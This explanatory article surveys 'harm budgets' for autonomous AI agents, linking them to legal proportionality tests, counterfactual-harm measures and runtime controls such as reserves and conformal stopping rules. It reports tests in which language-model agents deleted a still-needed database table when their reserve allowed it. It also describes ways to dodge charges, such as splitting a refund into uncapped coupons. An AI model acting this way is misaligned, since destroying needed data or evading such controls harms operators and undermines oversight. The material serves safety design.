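# Harm budgets for autonomous AI agents and the test of proportionality

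## What is a harm budget, and what do proportionality and necessity require?

A harm budget is a numerical limit, fixed in advance, on the harm or risk of harm that an operator will accept from an AI agent over a stated period or task. When the agent reaches the limit, it must stop or ask a person. An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a large language model, that acts through software tools, for example by paying invoices, deleting files or changing network settings. Some of these actions do damage even when they work as intended.

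A harm budget works like an expense account. Before each action, the operator's software estimates the harm and deducts that amount, the charge, from the balance. A running record of charges, the ledger, shows what remains. If $c_i$ is the charge for action $i$ and $B$ is the budget, the agent may take action $n$ on its own authority only if $c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n \le B$. Replenishment restores the balance, either on a fixed date or when someone with authority renews it. The charges are predictions, so the harm that actually occurs, the realised harm, may be larger or smaller.

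In a hypothetical case, a hospital runs an agent that defends its computer network. When the agent detects an intrusion, it may disconnect systems to stop the intruder from spreading, but staff lose access to those systems. The hospital allows the agent to cause up to 200 user-hours of lost service a month, where one user-hour is one staff member without a system for one hour. Cutting off 30 people for two hours uses 60 user-hours and leaves 140.

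### An unsettled vocabulary

Such a limit has no agreed name yet. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposed an "irreversibility budget" for military AI agents. Every tool call gets an irreversibility score between 0 and 1, and when the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent pauses until a human re-authorises it. Six months later Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, used the same name for a different quantity, while noting that an earlier proposal already had it. Their budget counts residual loss, which is what remains lost, at a chosen level of confidence, after refunds, cancellations and other means of recovery. The two measures can differ, since an unimportant email that can't be recalled might score high for irreversibility but cause almost no residual loss.

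*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) uses an insurance term, "reserve capital", for the harm budget. Each action has a price, called the toll, based on how much riskier it is than a safe default, a less harmful action that the contract specifies in advance. The agent's action is allowed only if the toll does not exceed the remaining reserve.

*CASEL* (2026), a method for agents that carry out long chains of tool calls, comes closest to a harm budget in the plain sense. Its optional ledger adds up the predicted harm of every step that the agent executes directly and blocks any step that would take the sum over a set limit. If each prediction is at least as large as the true expected harm of its step, the total expected harm of those steps stays within the limit. *CASEL* warns that estimates that are only right on average do not meet this condition. The result also covers only expected harm,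 so the harm from a single run can still exceed the limit.

Other uses of "budget" have little in common with a harm budget beyond the word. The "risk budget" in *CENTRY* (2026) is the greatest risk that a whole AI system may carry, divided among its datasets, hardware and models. The system must stay within this limit at all times, but individual actions don't use it up. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026), a budget is the most that undoing one action may cost. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a balance that drains while an agent holds elevated permissions and refills at a steady rate up to a maximum.

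### Four things the number can be

A figure such as "200 user-hours" or "$50,000" can set several kinds of limit, and discussions of agent safety often don't make clear which kind is meant. The simplest is a per-action cap, which limits each action but keeps no total. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's running example, a purchasing agent may place orders of up to $50,000 each, while the company tolerates $250,000 of exposure over a trading day. Counted at face value, five orders at the cap use up that tolerance, but the cap still allows a sixth. The $250,000 figure is a cumulative budget, which would block the sixth order even though the agent could have placed an identical one that morning.

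A limit can also apply to the probability of harm. *agent-risk* (2026), which deals with assessing changes to AI agents, classifies each episode as containing harm or not, and its test concerns the probability that it does. The hospital could adopt a rule of this kind by requiring that each disconnection have at most a 1% chance of interrupting patient care. A short delay at reception and the loss of records in an operating theatre would then each count as one interruption. The rule would not cap total harm either. Over 100 independent disconnections, each with exactly a 1% chance, the probability of at least one interruption is about 63%.

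An escalation threshold is a number above which a decision passes to a higher authority. In Chen's system, for example, when a refund exceeds a set amount, the software drafts it and queues it for a human signature. That amount does not change with the agent's remaining reserve, so a large refund needs a signature even when the reserve is large. Such a threshold determines who decides, but does not by itself make harm below it acceptable.

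Working designs combine these. Sahoo's limit is a cumulative budget that becomes an escalation threshold when the agent exhausts it. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design, an authority can approve an action that the budget would otherwise block, but the software counts that action against a separate, audited allowance and leaves the ordinary limit unchanged.

### Ceiling or entitlement

Even a purely cumulative figure can mean two things. If the hospital's 200 user-hours are a ceiling, any disconnection that would take the month's total above 200 is forbidden, but one that stays within the total may or may not be acceptable. If they are an entitlement, every disconnection that stays within the total is permitted. Neither meaning implies the other, so an operator who writes down only the number leaves the meaning unspecified.

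Mohammadi and Bindschaedler intend their budget as a ceiling, and contrast it with access control, the ordinary system of permissions that determines whether an agent may take an action at all. The budget is applied on top of those permissions and can only refuse actions they would allow. Chen's monetary cap, by contrast, also grants permission. A refund at or below the cap is pre-approved by contract, carries a toll of zero and goes through without escalation, while larger refunds are escalated.

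Armed forces have long set ceilings on harm in addition to the limits imposed by law. *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018) cites a 2010 directive in Afghanistan that required commanders approving an airstrike to determine that no civilians were present. This policy was stricter than the law, and all the legal duties governing a strike still applied.

### What the two legal tests ask

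Those duties include proportionality, a requirement found in many branches of law. In its most general form it sets the bad effects of an action against the aim that the action serves. Constitutional and human rights courts break it into stages. The UK Supreme Court's *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025) concerned people and companies affected by British sanctions against Russia, who argued that the measures interfered with their family life and property. The court upheld the sanctions. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Supreme Court upholds sanctions on Eugene Shvidler and Dalston Projects* (2025), it applied four questions from an earlier case, *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013):

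1. Legitimate aim: is the aim important enough to justify interfering with a fundamental right?
2. Suitability: is there a rational connection between the means and the aim?
3. Necessity: would a less intrusive measure have achieved the aim without compromising it?
4. Balancing: does the measure strike a fair balance between the rights of the individual and the general interest?

Under the 2013 judgment, a court at the balancing stage counts the importance of the aim only to the extent that the measure will contribute to achieving it. A court would therefore give national security little weight in favor of a measure that barely advances it, even though the aim itself is important.

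In the law of armed conflict, Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions prohibits an attack that "may be expected to cause" civilian deaths, civilian injuries or damage to civilian objects, alone or together, if that incidental harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Incidental harm is harm to third parties that the attacker foresees but does not aim at. Article 57 sets out related duties for those who plan and decide attacks. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose means and methods to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm. Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the incidental harm would be excessive.

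Gillard points out that the advantage in the wartime comparison must be direct and military, so political or economic gains do not count. The harm, however, can be indirect. If an attack on a power station would foreseeably stop water purification and spread disease, the disease belongs in the assessment. A hospital agent also has to deal with indirect harm when the loss of one system delays work that depends on it.

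Human rights lawyers often use "proportionality" for all four questions together, including necessity. Protocol I separates the duty to minimise harm from the ban on excessive harm. In *Proportionate Defense*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan explains that necessity compares a defensive act with other ways of averting the same threat, while proportionality compares it with doing nothing to avert the threat. Suppose the only way to avoid a vicious pinch is to kill the person about to pinch. The killing is necessary, because nothing milder would work, but it is wildly disproportionate, so the victim has to put up with the pinch. The distinction matters because a defender whose act fails only the necessity test can still avert the harm by gentler means, whereas one whose act is necessary but disproportionate has no permissible defence.

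McMahan also distinguishes harm to people who have made themselves liable to it, such as a culpable attacker, from harm to everyone else. On his account, harming people who are not liable is justifiable only when it is necessary to prevent substantially greater harm to others who are also not liable. The doctors, clerks and patients who lose a service when the hospital's agent disconnects a system are not liable, so preventing an equal amount of harm to others would not justify harming them.

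### Where a budget and the tests part ways

Both legal tests require an estimate of what the particular action will achieve. Gillard writes that in war, the harm expected from a specific attack must be weighed against the advantage anticipated from that same attack. In the sanctions case, the court had to ask what the measures would contribute to their aim. The hospital, however, sets its budget of 200 user-hours on the first of the month, before anyone knows which intrusions will come or what stopping them will be worth. A budget compares harm only with a fixed limit. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's admission procedure adds the new charge to the exposure already on the ledger and compares the sum with the limit, without considering what the purchase would accomplish. Chen's toll does involve a comparison with a safe default, but that default depends only on the class of action, whatever the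 emergency. Whether a more sophisticated number could capture the benefit in advance is a separate dispute, but a plain total does not, so it can permit disproportionate actions and block proportionate ones.

Suppose the hospital's agent has all 200 of the month's user-hours available when it finds a cryptocurrency miner, a program that steals computing power, on the server that holds medication records for intensive care. The miner slows the server a little but does not copy data or spread. Removing it means taking the server offline for two hours, which would leave 15 doctors and nurses without records of doses and allergies and use 30 user-hours of the budget. The disconnection is well within the budget, and it passes the necessity test if no milder step would remove the miner. But it is disproportionate because, compared with leaving the miner alone, it exposes intensive-care patients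 to medication errors for the sake of a slightly faster server.

A better unit would not necessarily solve this problem. The current unit counts an hour without medication records the same as an hour without the canteen's booking system. But if the hospital counted each intensive-care hour five times, the charge would rise to 150 and still fit within the budget, and the benefit would be as small as before.

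Now suppose that ransomware, which encrypts files and holds them for payment, gets into the administrative network. The agent estimates an even chance that it will spread to the clinical systems and leave 600 staff without them for 24 hours, an expected loss of 7,200 user-hours. Disconnecting the administrative network would stop the spread but leave 120 clerical staff without service for three hours, a loss of 360 user-hours. No narrower disconnection would work. The expected harm prevented is twenty times the harm caused, before counting any injury to patients. The disconnection is therefore necessary and proportionate, but it would exceed the agent's monthly budget even if the agent had used none of it.

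A strict ceiling of 200 user-hours works for the miner, as long as a separate check determines whether a disconnection within the budget is worth its harm. In the ransomware case, the ceiling forbids the only action that would spare the hospital a far larger loss. If the 200 user-hours are instead a threshold for escalation, a person decides what to do about the ransomware, which helps if they respond before the clinical systems go down. The threshold doesn't help with the miner, because a disconnection that causes 30 user-hours of harm doesn't trigger escalation.

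## How can harm be measured so that it can be charged to a budget?

When the agent cuts 30 people off from a system for two hours, the hospital records 60 user-hours in its ledger. That figure is an accurate measure of the harm only if the system would otherwise have worked. If the intruder was about to crash it anyway, the agent did those 30 people little or no harm. A charge therefore needs a baseline, the alternative course of events to which the operator compares the agent's action.

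Under what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account of harm, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned this account into a formula in *Counterfactual harm*.

### Counterfactual harm

The formula needs a default action $\bar a$ to serve as the baseline and a utility function $U$, which scores how good each outcome is for the person affected. It also needs a causal model, which specifies how outcomes depend on actions and on background facts such as a patient's genes. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in circumstances $x$, and outcome $y$ follows. When the possible outcomes form a list, the harm is

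$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome that the default action would have produced. For each possible value $y^*$, the formula weights the utility the person lost by the probability of $y^*$, given what did happen. If the person did at least as well as under the default, the loss is zero, so one patient's gain cannot cancel another's injury. Averaging $h$ over the possible results of an action gives its expected harm, which an operator can calculate beforehand and use as the charge.

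Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the 20% who are allergic to it. Treatment 1 never kills a patient who would have recovered without it, so its harm compared with no treatment is zero. If the allergy is unrelated to a patient's ability to recover unaided, half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1 deaths per patient. For every 100 patients, treatment 2 saves 40 who would have died and kills 10 who would have lived, while treatment 1 saves 30 and kills none, so both save a net 30 lives.

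A measure is "factual" if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome that occurs. Survival statistics are factual, and they are identical for the two treatments. A designer could distinguish the treatments by counting a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1, but Richens and colleagues prove that no factual scoring rule is safe in all conditions. As long as outcomes matter enough to the person affected, some change in conditions will always lead a system that maximises the score to choose a needlessly harmful action, meaning that another action would do less harm without lowering expected utility.

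The theorem concerns scores that a system maximises, but a fixed table of charges has a similar weakness. Suppose a new strain of the disease kills everyone left untreated. Treatment 2 then no longer kills anyone who would have recovered without it, but a surcharge written for the old strain would still apply.

Counterfactual harm also differs from financial risk. In another of the paper's examples, an AI assistant can make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to whatever Alice's investment returns. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade. Depending on the size of the penalty, it rescales or cancels the investment instead, because it treats market swings as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises counterfactual harm has no reason to avoid the trade, because it leaves Alice $10 better off however the investment performs.

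### A rival definition

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility $d$, a level of welfare that the person can reasonably expect. If an action causes outcome $o$ where an alternative would have led to $o'$, the harm relative to that alternative is

$$\max\{0,\;\min(d,u(o'))-u(o)\}$$

The harm of the action is the largest such figure across all the alternatives. In their example, a diner owes a customary $20 tip but has only $5 in cash. If she leaves $1, she harms the waiter by $4, since $5 was the most she could have given. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more does not harm him.

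This definition changes the figures for the two treatments. If the default is a cure, treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, because 20% die after it and each of them had an 80% chance of being saved by treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms 20%, because it directly causes every death that follows it. Beckers and colleagues object to using "no treatment" as the baseline because a doctor who treated nobody would then harm nobody.

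In an appendix to *Counterfactual harm*, Richens and colleagues reply that medicine normally measures a drug's harm against a placebo, not against whichever drug would have turned out best for each patient. This is a strong point for a budget, because nobody knows in advance which patients treatment 1 will fail, so a 16% charge partly penalises the doctor for lacking hindsight. The appendix also describes a thief who takes money from Bob and a sympathetic colleague who then replaces it. If the default is the amount Bob started with, the theft counts as harmless because he ends up no worse off.

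### Choosing the baseline

Richens and colleagues let whoever is assessing the harm choose the default action to compare against, and their examples show that the right choice often depends on duties. When a doctor fails to give the standard treatment, the natural default is giving it. For a passer-by who owes the patient nothing, the default is not treating, so walking past causes no harm, even if it is wrong for other reasons. An agent that a hospital deploys to defend its network is more like the doctor than the passer-by.

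Suppose this agent finds an intruder in the laboratory network and disconnects the whole network. Fifty staff lose service for four hours, or 200 user-hours in total. If nobody had responded, the intruder would have crashed the machines of 20 of those staff for the same four hours. The safe default, blocking one server, would have stopped the intruder and cut off only 10 of those 20. A competent engineer would have disconnected the whole network, as the agent did, but restored it after three hours. The charges in user-hours are:

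| What the agent does | Compared with inaction | Compared with the safe default | Compared with a competent engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnects the network | 120 | 160 | 50 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 40 | 20 |

With inaction as the baseline, the agent is charged for the 30 people who would have kept their service. But it is charged nothing for inaction, however much damage the intruder does, which is the objection Beckers and colleagues raised. The engineer is a good baseline for judging the agent's competence, but it leaves 150 of the 200 lost user-hours uncharged, so the budget no longer limits disruption. With the safe default as the baseline, the agent is charged for both overreaction and neglect, and the operator can specify the default in advance, as Chen's insurance contracts do. It is probably the best of the three for a budget, though someone still has to predict how well the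 default would have worked. If blocking one server would have failed to stop the intruder, the disconnection should be charged less.

Whichever baseline the operator chooses, it has to stay fixed. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, a critique that shares its main title with the 2022 paper, describe a hypothetical choice of tuberculosis treatments:

- With no treatment, one-sixth of patients die and the rest keep a latent infection.
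- Strong antibiotics cure half of patients, with side effects, and leave the other half with extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis.
- Weak antibiotics cure one-sixth without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant form, which is still worse than a latent infection.

Switching from no treatment to strong antibiotics makes at most half of patients worse off, and switching from strong to weak antibiotics also makes at most half worse off. But weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. An operator who updated the baseline after each change could approve both without ever seeing their combined harm.

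### Estimating what did not happen

Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. A trial of either treatment in the first example would show that 50% of patients survive without it and 80% with it, which is compatible with any harm rate from 0% to 20%. The actual rates, 0% for treatment 1 and 10% for treatment 2, are known only because the example specifies how each treatment works. A cautious operator with only trial data would have to charge 20% for both, so the charge would no longer distinguish between them as intended.

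*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) addresses this problem for systems trained to make a series of decisions. It distinguishes the harm rate, the share of people who do worse than they would have under a reference action, from the harm value, the average size of the loss. A budget for total harm needs the harm value, because the harm rate counts small and large losses equally. Estimating either one requires the correlation between a person's outcomes under the action taken and under the reference action. No data can reveal that correlation, so the paper recommends trying a range of values for it.

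The range can matter a lot. Suppose an action raises the average outcome by 1 point over the alternative, and outcomes under each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. By the formula, the harm rate is about 36% if the two outcomes are uncorrelated and 13% if their correlation is 0.9.

More data of the same kind would not help to measure counterfactual harm. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) proved that, under standard assumptions, data can determine the average of a counterfactual loss only if the loss is a sum of terms, one for each possible outcome. Counterfactual harm does not meet this condition because it depends on pairs of outcomes, such as dying with treatment and surviving without it.

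Sawant and Stensrud prefer a measure that researchers can estimate from trials. Their "interventionist" harm exists only if average utility is lower under the new treatment than under the existing one. By that standard, neither treatment in the first example does harm compared with no treatment, even though treatment 2 needlessly kills 10 in every 100 patients. A budget meant to protect particular people should count those deaths, even if that makes harm harder to estimate.

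Counterfactual harm is harder to apply when outcomes are pure chance. In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) imagine switching from a gun that kills one player in six to one that kills one in seven. If the two results are independent, there is a 6/42 chance that the switch saves the player and a 5/42 chance that it kills someone who would have lived. They criticise decision rules that weight harm above benefit, because such rules can favour the deadlier gun. A harm budget has the same problem, because it would charge 5/42 of a death for a switch that makes the player safer.

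They propose averaging over chance first and then comparing each player's probability of survival, which rises from 5/6 to 6/7. By that measure, the switch does no harm. They would keep the original count when outcomes depend on fixed traits, as with two snakebite antidotes that each fail in people with a different genetic condition.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) disagree in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. They prove that preferences that depend on what would otherwise have happened can be fully consistent, and argue that such preferences look reasonable when the same numbers describe a different case. If cash bail prevented rearrest for 6 in 42 defendants but caused it for 5 in 42, a judge might sensibly hesitate to impose it. They also show that there is more than one way to average first, and that averaging first can make choices inconsistent.

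The bail example does not justify charging for the safer gun. If the hospital's agent moves files to a server that randomly fails slightly less often, charging it for the cases that turn out worse by chance would only discourage maintenance. The operator can avoid this by averaging over random equipment faults before comparing outcomes. It can still count harm person by person when an action predictably hurts some people and helps others.

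### Adding up harm to different people

A budget needs one total, and the obvious method is to add up everyone's expected harm. Beckers and colleagues argue that this can give unacceptable answers. A policy that harms 1,000 people chosen at random from a population of 100,000 has the same total as one that harms 1,000 members of a single poor minority, but most people would judge the two very differently.

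The hospital's user-hours have the same problem. Suppose the agent can contain an intrusion either by cutting off 120 of the hospital's 600 staff for half an hour or by cutting off the five pharmacists for 12 hours. Each option comes to 60 user-hours, although the second closes the pharmacy for a whole shift.

Beckers and colleagues suggest adding a penalty $\alpha$ when the average harm to a listed group exceeds the average for the whole population by more than $\beta$. Let $\alpha$ be 100 user-hours and $\beta$ two hours per person. The average loss across all staff is 0.1 hours under both options. Under the first option, nobody loses more than half an hour, so the charge stays at 60 user-hours. Under the second, the pharmacists lose 12 hours each, so the charge rises from 60 to 160 user-hours.

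The operator has to list the protected groups in advance and choose both numbers. The method also has to be adapted for use with a ledger. If the agent cuts off the pharmacists eight times in a month for an hour and a half each time, no single action triggers the penalty, but each pharmacist loses 12 hours. The test should therefore apply to each group's running total.

The same paper also considers adjusting probabilities to match how people react to risk. For example, people often treat the small chance of a fatal car crash as zero. Such adjustments may describe behaviour well, but they would make a harm budget unreliable. If the operator rounded a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious injury down to zero, the agent could take 1,000 such risks without any charge, even though they would be expected to cause one serious injury.

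### One scale or several budgets

User-hours measure lost service, but the hospital's agent can also cost money, expose patient records and contribute to injuries. One solution is to convert all harms to a single scale. If $C_k$ is the month's total charge for harm of kind $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight given to that kind, the agent must keep $\sum_k w_k C_k \le B$. The alternative is to set a separate budget $B_k$ for each kind and require $C_k \le B_k$ for every $k$.

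When harms are measured on a single scale, the weights can determine which option is less harmful. Suppose that shutting down a records system loses 50 user-hours, while keeping it running during the clean-up loses five user-hours and exposes 40 patient records. Shutting down is worse if an exposed record counts as one user-hour (50 against 45), but better if it counts as two (50 against 85). Sawant and Stensrud give two utility scales for the tuberculosis outcomes that order the outcomes the same way and differ only in the distances between them. One scale puts strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, and the other reverses that order.

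A single scale also allows trades that few people would accept. As Beckers and colleagues note, if a headache has any positive weight, then enough headaches add up to more than a death. Avoiding minor harms also leaves an agent with budget that it can use to risk a serious one. If the hospital counts a serious injury as 10,000 units, and the agent has 200 units left because it has caused few outages that month, it can accept a 2% chance of injuring someone.

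*Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a question-answering agent's task with separate limits on tool calls, generated text and expected harm. Harm here means the loss in quality when the agent replaces its original answer with a worse one. Because the limits are separate, the agent cannot make up for a worse answer by using fewer tool calls. In practice, the software applies fixed rules about when a rewrite is safe instead of calculating the expected harm.

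Separate limits for each kind of harm are rigid. With a limit of 50 exposed records, the agent could not expose a 51st even to save 1,000 user-hours of service. Separate limits also don't determine which permitted option is better when one disrupts more service and another exposes more records. And the limit on injuries cannot be zero, because almost any disconnection in a hospital carries some small risk to patients.

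A mixed design would suit the hospital better. Money and lost service can share a scale, since the hospital already trades one for the other when it pays for overtime or backup equipment. Privacy and injury would each have a separate limit, so that a month with few outages would not allow the agent to put patients at more risk. The limit for injury would be a very small expected number of injuries per month.

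## How does a budget govern a single agent?

Once harms have charges, software has to check them while the agent works. The idea of limiting a system's total charges while it pursues a goal is older than today's agents and comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the standard framework, the constrained Markov decision process, to Altman (1998). A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Every run $\tau$ of the policy produces a total reward $R(\tau)$ and a total cost $C(\tau)$. In the form given by *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the problem is

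$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le \kappa$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible runs and $\kappa$ is the limit. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) accordingly counts a policy as safe if its expected cost is below the limit.

A limit on average harm can allow rare disasters. Suppose the hospital sets $\kappa$ at 200 user-hours a month. Policy A loses exactly 150 every month. Policy B loses 50 in 99 months out of 100 and 10,000 in the remaining month, for an average of 149.5. Both policies count as safe, and B looks slightly safer because its average is lower.

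One remedy is to measure tail risk, the risk of rare outcomes with very large losses. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) uses conditional value-at-risk, the average of all outcomes worse than a chosen cut-off. Over the worst 5% of months, policy A averages 150 user-hours and policy B averages 2,040. A limit of 200 on this average would allow A and rule out B.

Both kinds of limit apply only when a policy is chosen. If policy B then has its bad month, nothing in the formula stops the agent at 200 user-hours. Four designs from 2026 instead check an agent's actions while it runs.

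### Adding up irreversibility

Sahoo's irreversibility budget adapts the constrained approach to agents whose sequence of tool calls nobody can list in advance. The score for each call reflects how far its effects can be undone, how much it affects and how urgently someone would have to reverse it. A read-only database query scores 0, and transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. If $\iota(a_j)$ is the score of call $j$, the running total after $t$ calls is

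$$I_C(t)=\sum_{j=1}^{t}\iota(a_j)$$

The agent pauses for re-authorisation when this total reaches the commander's limit $I_B$. It must also show the calls it plans to make and how much of the budget they would use, so that the commander can step in earlier.

The formula counts only calls the agent has already made, so the total can exceed the limit. With a limit of 3 and a total of 2.9, the agent could still make a fully irreversible call and would pause only at 3.9. Checking the projected total before each call would prevent this.

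If the software enforces the pause, the total score between two authorisations stays below $I_B+1$. This limits scores, which may not track harm. Ten calls that score 0.1 use as much of the budget as one weapons authorisation. Because no call can score above 1, wiping every patient's records can score at most 1 more than wiping one patient's.

The score does not reflect what a call would achieve. The commander can consider that when setting or renewing the budget, but the software does not account for it between those decisions.

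### Pricing each action against a reserve

Chen's tolls and reserve capital are part of the Actuarial Action Interface, a system that sits between the agent and its tools. The language model can only propose actions and never holds the credentials for a database or payment service. The interface sorts each proposal into one of seven classes using facts from the tool's specification, such as whether the action moves money, rather than the agent's description of the action.

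| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Count the rows in a table | The action itself |
| Additive write | Add a log entry | The action itself |
| Low monetary | Issue a coupon within the cap | The action itself |
| Modifying write | Update a customer's address | Record the change without applying it |
| Destructive | Delete a table | Log the proposed deletion |
| High monetary | Pay a refund above the cap | Draft it for human approval |
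| External commitment | Email a customer | Escalate to a human |

Actions in the first three classes have no toll. For the rest, Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, defines the toll as

$$c(a)=\rho(L_a)-\rho(L_{a^0})$$

Here $L_a$ is the eventual loss if the agent takes action $a$, and $L_{a^0}$ is the loss if it takes the safe default. The function $\rho$ turns an uncertain loss into a single number. Chen's standard choice, $\rho(L)=\frac{1}{\gamma}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma L}]$, gives extra weight to large losses, and $\gamma$ sets how much. With $\gamma=0.05$, $\rho$ is 1 for a certain loss of 1 but about 18 for a 1% chance of losing 100, although the average loss is 1 in both cases. A negative toll counts as zero, so an agent cannot earn credit by reducing risk.

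Each proposal then goes through three steps:

1. Quote: the software estimates the toll and adds a safety margin.
2. Bind: if the remaining reserve covers the quote, the software deducts it and issues a token for that one action. If not, it substitutes the safe default or escalates.
3. Commit: the software executes the action only if the token still matches it and the data behind the quote have not changed. Otherwise it prices the action again or falls back on the safe default.

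The guarantee applies to each whole run, not only to the average across runs. Suppose each quote covers the action's extra loss relative to the safe default, except with probability $\alpha_s$, and these probabilities add up to at most $\alpha$. Then, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the total extra loss never exceeds the total reserved. For 20 actions and $\alpha=5\%$, split equally, each quote may fall short at most 0.25% of the time. The guarantee does not limit the loss in the remaining runs, which may be up to 5% of all runs.

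The guarantee also depends on the quotes being high enough. Chen notes that a common way of setting the safety margin from past cases assumes that new cases resemble the past ones. That assumption generally fails when the agent's choices depend on the quotes, for example when it tries something else after a refusal. Chen did not directly test whether the quotes cover losses on fresh data, and left that for later work.

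Chen tested the system in four environments and measured how much reserve each needed before the software released half of the agent's authority. In most of the tests, authority meant the agent's actions weighted by class and size.

| Environment | Material | Reserve needed |
|---|---|---|
| Refund simulator | 5 customer-service scenarios | 289 |
| Online retail | 30 published agent runs, with 43 priced actions | 576 |
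| Airline bookings | 30 published agent runs, with 48 priced actions | 1,014 |
| Database | 360 recorded runs by three models | 6,457 |

The largest requirement is 22 times the smallest, so a reserve that suits one job may be useless or dangerous in another. One passage in the paper puts the database figure above 8,000. But the software had released 55% of authority at a reserve of 8,000, which fits the lower figure.

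In the refund simulator, the reserve did better than a per-action cap. The cap released 75% of authority with an average loss of $287, while a reserve of 700 released 77% with a loss of $147. Losses rose less gradually in the database results, where raising the reserve by 4%, from 6,250 to 6,500, more than quadrupled the average loss, from $227 to $947. The larger reserve was just enough to cover deleting a table. With no control at all, the average loss was about $1,075.

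Chen also ran a live test in which GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 worked on a real database. The models were asked either to retire a table that looked unused but was still needed, or to clear out old rows. With a reserve of 500, the software prevented the loss in all 30 runs, even though the models proposed an average of 1.0 to 2.4 more priced actions after the first refusal. With a reserve of 6,500, each GPT model deleted the table in all five of its runs, and DeepSeek deleted it in two of five.

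The low-reserve result shows that the models could not get around a refusal. It is little evidence of whether the prices were right, because the reserve of 500 was too small to cover any of the harmful actions, so a flat ban on those actions would have worked as well.

Further tests exposed ways to avoid the charge. A $500 refund required a reserve of 675, so an agent with a balance of 500 could not issue it. But ten $50 coupons went through without any charge because each was within the monetary cap. Chen's revised contract instead bases the charge on $E$, the running total for each customer over a set period. When $E$ exceeds $50, the total charge is $1.5\times(E-50)$. The first coupon still incurs no charge, but each later one adds 75, so the charge for ten coupons is also 675.

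An agent with a reserve of 500 could still issue seven coupons, worth $350, before running out. The revised contract therefore prices the whole set before the first coupon goes out, so the software must recognise the set in advance. The pricing rule also works only within one account of this kind, so an agent that can spread payments over several accounts might escape it. Fleets of agents, for which Mohammadi and Bindschaedler designed their budget, raise further problems.

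### Calibrating when to stop

CARB, short for Conformal Agent Risk Budget, limits how often an agent's runs contain harm. In *G-CARB*, Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) designed it for harm that develops over several steps. An agent might read a private certificate, copy part of it into a note and later email the note outside the organisation. Someone who checked only the email could miss the leak.

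Before each action, a scoring program rates the risk from 0 to 1, using the proposed action and records of earlier steps. The agent continues while the score is at most a threshold $\lambda$. The first time the score exceeds $\lambda$, the agent stops before acting and hands over to a person or an isolated test environment.

To choose $\lambda$, the operator replays $n$ recorded episodes, which are complete runs made without the stopping rule. For each possible threshold, the software finds where episode $i$ would have stopped. It sets $L_i(\lambda)$ to 1 if harm had already occurred by then and to 0 otherwise. CARB uses the highest threshold that satisfies

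$$\frac{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

The "risk budget" $\alpha$ is the share of episodes in which the operator will accept harm. It is therefore a limit on probability and not a running total. Suppose the operator has 99 recorded episodes and accepts harm in 10%:

| Threshold | Episodes with harm before stopping | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 7% |
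| 0.6 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 14 | 15% |

CARB sets the threshold at 0.6. The extra 1 in the formula counts the next episode as harmful, which guards against a sample that happens to contain little harm. Because of this extra 1, a stricter budget needs more episodes. With nine episodes, the formula gives at least 1/10 even if none contains harm, so no threshold can meet a 5% budget, which requires at least 19 episodes.

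Yu and colleagues prove that the probability of harm in a new episode is then at most $\alpha$, averaged over the possible calibration samples. The proof requires the recorded and new episodes to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A new type of attack on the hospital would break this condition, and an update to the agent's model could also break it. Even when the condition holds, the harm rate in a particular month can exceed $\alpha$.

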